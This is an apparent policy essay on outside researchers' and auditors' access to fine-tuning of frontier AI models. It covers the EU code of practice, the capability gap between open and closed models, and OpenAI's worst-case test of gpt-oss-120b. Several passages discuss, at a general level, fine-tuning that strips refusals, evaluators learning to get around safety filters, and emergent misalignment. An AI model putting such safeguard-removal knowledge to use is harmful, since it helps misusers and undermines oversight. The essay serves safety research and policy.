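Researchers can also use fine-tuning to study how training on one task changes behaviour on others. They found emergent misalignment in GPT-4o through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. Such experiments can be cheap. At OpenAI's price of $25 per million training tokens, one pass through 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each costs $75.

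Developers can offer a partial substitute for fine-tuning access, a "helpful-only" version of a model that they have not trained to refuse. An auditor can use it to test directly for dangerous abilities, but not to find out how easily fine-tuning removes the released model's refusals or how it affects the rest of the model's behaviour.

### Projects that researchers gave up

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Nearly three-quarters of the papers on alignment, which aims to make models behave as their users want, involved fine-tuning. None of those 19 papers studied a model through a company's API. In 11 of them the researchers or their organization had built the model, and in the other 8 they used an open one.

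Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said access largely determined which projects they took on. One said that without a practical way to fine-tune, "I basically won't be able to do the project". The largest open models were no help because training them was too expensive and complicated.

Open-weight models have improved greatly since 2023, so many of those projects are probably possible now, but research on the newest closed models is still not possible. *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap in access between a company's staff and outside safety researchers may grow.

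Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a research API with at least supervised fine-tuning, and more flexible methods for trusted researchers. They also said companies should explain how the training works and keep old models available so that others can check published results. OpenAI, by contrast, will shut down the tuned copies of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in January, and other researchers will no longer be able to examine copies that earlier studies relied on. They can still repeat the experiments on open-weight models or, as paying customers, on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

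### Is it safe to let auditors train a model?

Some auditing needs no training. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back (2024)* argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, which lets them see only a model's answers. Black-box tests are easy to repeat and measure how the system behaves in practice. This is a fair point about a model that only the company can train, since an auditor who retrains it is studying a version that no customer can use.

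Casper and colleagues reply that weights can leak and that developers sometimes release them or open a model to fine-tuning. The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside testing, recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access where users have it, so a company that closes fine-tuning to customers also weakens auditors' case for getting it.

Bucknall and Trager say one of the biggest obstacles to wider access is that it could help dangerous abilities spread. They suggest giving trusted researchers more access under confidentiality agreements, with an independent board deciding case by case. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters will learn how to get around them. A leak of that knowledge would help attackers.

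Casper and colleagues think companies can manage these risks. Auditors can work through an API that doesn't release the weights, or on the company's premises, as more than 300 international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Employees may be more likely than auditors to leak secrets, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

The argument that outsiders can fine-tune a model without receiving its weights is convincing for supervised fine-tuning, because thousands of OpenAI's customers have done it. The harder problem is that an auditor could end up with a dangerous copy of a very capable model. But OpenAI and Anthropic already give vetted security firms models that refuse fewer requests, so they have a way to decide whom to trust with such a copy.

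Providing access also takes up the company's staff time. Casper and colleagues note that setting up a good fine-tuning run can take weeks or months, so auditors would work much faster with the developer's own code and settings.

### What outside testers receive

Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers and sometimes the reasoning traces. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning on the tester's own data and a limited view of the model's internal activity. White-box access adds full access to that activity and lets testers change the rule that training follows.

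Outside testers of the leading models often get only black-box access. Charnock and colleagues give a 2023 example of a company offering supervised fine-tuning, and they report that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Anthropic's outside evaluators used its API, with settings that prevented the company from storing their tests.

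Government institutes have received more access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety filters and details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues do not mention fine-tuning as part of this access, but they relied on public information, and the companies may not have disclosed everything they gave the institutes.

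Time is another limit. AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would leave little time for a fine-tuning experiment even if Anthropic allowed one.

OpenAI has subsidized researchers' use of its models and let research institutions apply to its early reinforcement fine-tuning program. Subsidies make experiments cheaper but don't give researchers permission to train a closed model. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended a program run through an independent intermediary. Under such a program, a company would no longer decide alone who could study its models.

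### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies that make the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2, 2026, including by demanding access to models.

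Companies promise in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security (2025)* to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, with exceptions such as when a model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe. Evaluators should get adequate access, which may include the model's internal activity and a version with the fewest safety measures. The code describes 20 business days as suitable for most tests.

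After release, companies must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions on the market. The companies normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

The code does not include fine-tuning in its list of the access that evaluators should get. But elsewhere it names fine-tuning as a way to bring out a model's full abilities, and it requires tests of whether safeguards survive "fine-tuning attacks". Outside evaluators work under the same rules, so they could argue that they need to fine-tune the model. A company could reply that its own staff can do the fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues think companies could safely offer fine-tuning to evaluators today, but they accept that the code is open to interpretation.

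The code supports releasing models in stages, for example by "limiting API access to vetted users", widening access gradually or holding back a model's weights at first. Programs like OpenAI's Daybreak fit this description. The code may also encourage companies to keep fine-tuning closed, because they can more easily show that safeguards are robust if customers can't remove them through fine-tuning.

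### How far behind are open-weight models?

A person who can't fine-tune the best closed model can train the best open-weight one instead, so how much the limits protect the public depends partly on the gap in ability between the two. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into one index of general ability. AISI and Epoch AI have also measured the gap in computer security.

| Measure | Date published | How far open-weight models trailed |
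|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, computer security | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, computer security | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI found that the gap in computer security had narrowed from 6–10 months, while Epoch AI's figure for general ability rose slightly. The two groups use different tests, so comparing AISI's July result with Epoch AI's October result does not show that the security gap widened again.

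The averages can also hide large differences between tasks. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reported that open models still had not matched OpenAI's o1 after 11 months on one set of unusual machine-learning problems. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that open models would not keep up in every area. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, was probably the best open-weight model for computer security, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

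Epoch AI's index also allows a direct comparison with the closed models that customers have been able to train. A higher score means greater general ability.

| Model | Who could fine-tune it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI customers, from April 2025 | 137.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Anyone, from August 2025 | 140.8 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI's verified organizations, from May 2025 | 146.9 |
| GPT-5 | Invited customers | 150.0 |
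| Kimi K2.6 | Anyone, from April 2026 | 151.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google Cloud customers, from June 2026 | 156.3 |

The scores are uncertain by several points, so Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5 are roughly level, but GPT-4.1 is clearly weaker than Kimi K2.6. When OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service in May 2026, someone who wanted to train a model for harmful purposes could already download one better than GPT-4.1.

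The EU code applies similar reasoning to stolen weights. It exempts a model from the code's security commitment if anyone can download a more capable model.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, by contrast, scored above the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. Google's customers could therefore fine-tune a stronger model than Kimi K2.6, so Google's own checks mattered more.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate how dangerous the model could become in the wrong hands. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. Even then, it did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below OpenAI's "High" risk level in both areas.

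The specially trained model might have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. But OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b's scores on most of the biology tests.

OpenAI had an interest in concluding that it could release the model, and it set the risk threshold itself. But the test was demanding, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. The result was reassuring about open-weight models in August 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about those of late 2026. Kimi K2.6 scored 11 points above gpt-oss-120b on Epoch AI's index, and newer models have followed it.

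### Where customers and misusers go

Customers who leave closed fine-tuning services have better alternatives than they used to. Harvey and Cursor have reportedly begun training their own models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. This evidence shows that customers could move, but not how many of OpenAI's fine-tuning customers have.

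Closing a hosted fine-tuning service can increase or reduce accidental damage to models, depending on how many customers switch to training open-weight models. A company that trains one on its own machines has no provider to screen its data or test the result. Suppose 1,000 customers lose access to a hosted service where 1% of them, or 10, would have ended up with a damaged copy. If 300 of them train open-weight models without testing them, and 10% of those models turn out damaged, there will be 30 damaged copies. If only 50 do so and the rest switch to prompting, there will be 5.

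People who want to misuse a model have even less need for a closed provider. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, so they might not have to fine-tune such a model at all. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that open-weight models are much cheaper to run, and that their safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access.

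The danger has already been demonstrated. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

Government oversight has concentrated on closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risk of leading models leaves out open ones. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, argues that openness also helps defenders. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

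### How much protection do a few months buy?

Suppose a new closed model can find a kind of software flaw that defenders need nine months to fix. Systems would be exposed for nine months if misusers could use that ability immediately, but for only two and a half if they had to wait six and a half months for an open-weight model with the same ability. The delay helps only if defenders can use the closed model in the meantime, and Glasswing and Daybreak are meant to give them that access.

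The same delay helps less when defences take longer to build. If a hospital needs 60 months to replace vulnerable equipment, a delay of 6.5 months cuts its exposure to 53.5 months.

These examples overstate what limits on fine-tuning achieve on their own. The delay comes from all of a company's safeguards together, including secret weights, refusals and filters. Banning fine-tuning adds little if filters would stop nearly all dangerous use of a tuned copy, but it could account for much of the delay if refusals are the main safeguard, as they seem to be for GPT-5.6 Sol's advanced security work.

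Limiting fine-tuning therefore gives modest, temporary protection when the model is among the strongest, and almost none once open-weight models have overtaken it. If open-weight models kept catching up at the recent pace, they would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. A company that wanted to keep its limits in line with the risk could review them every few months and open a model to fine-tuning once a stronger one is free to download.

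The limits would be more valuable if the gap between closed and open models widened, or if closed models made another sudden jump like the one AISI saw in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Model size could also help, since fewer people can train a model with a trillion parameters than one that fits on two graphics cards. The limits would be less valuable if someone stole the weights, successfully distilled the models or found an easy way around the filters on ordinary use.

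Repeating OpenAI's worst-case test on the best open-weight models of late 2026 would improve the estimate most. If specially trained versions of GLM 5.3 or Kimi K3 reached OpenAI's "High" level, limits on fine-tuning closed models of similar ability would do little to stop a determined misuser. If those versions stayed well below that level, the closed companies' lead would still be keeping dangerous abilities out of misusers' reach.
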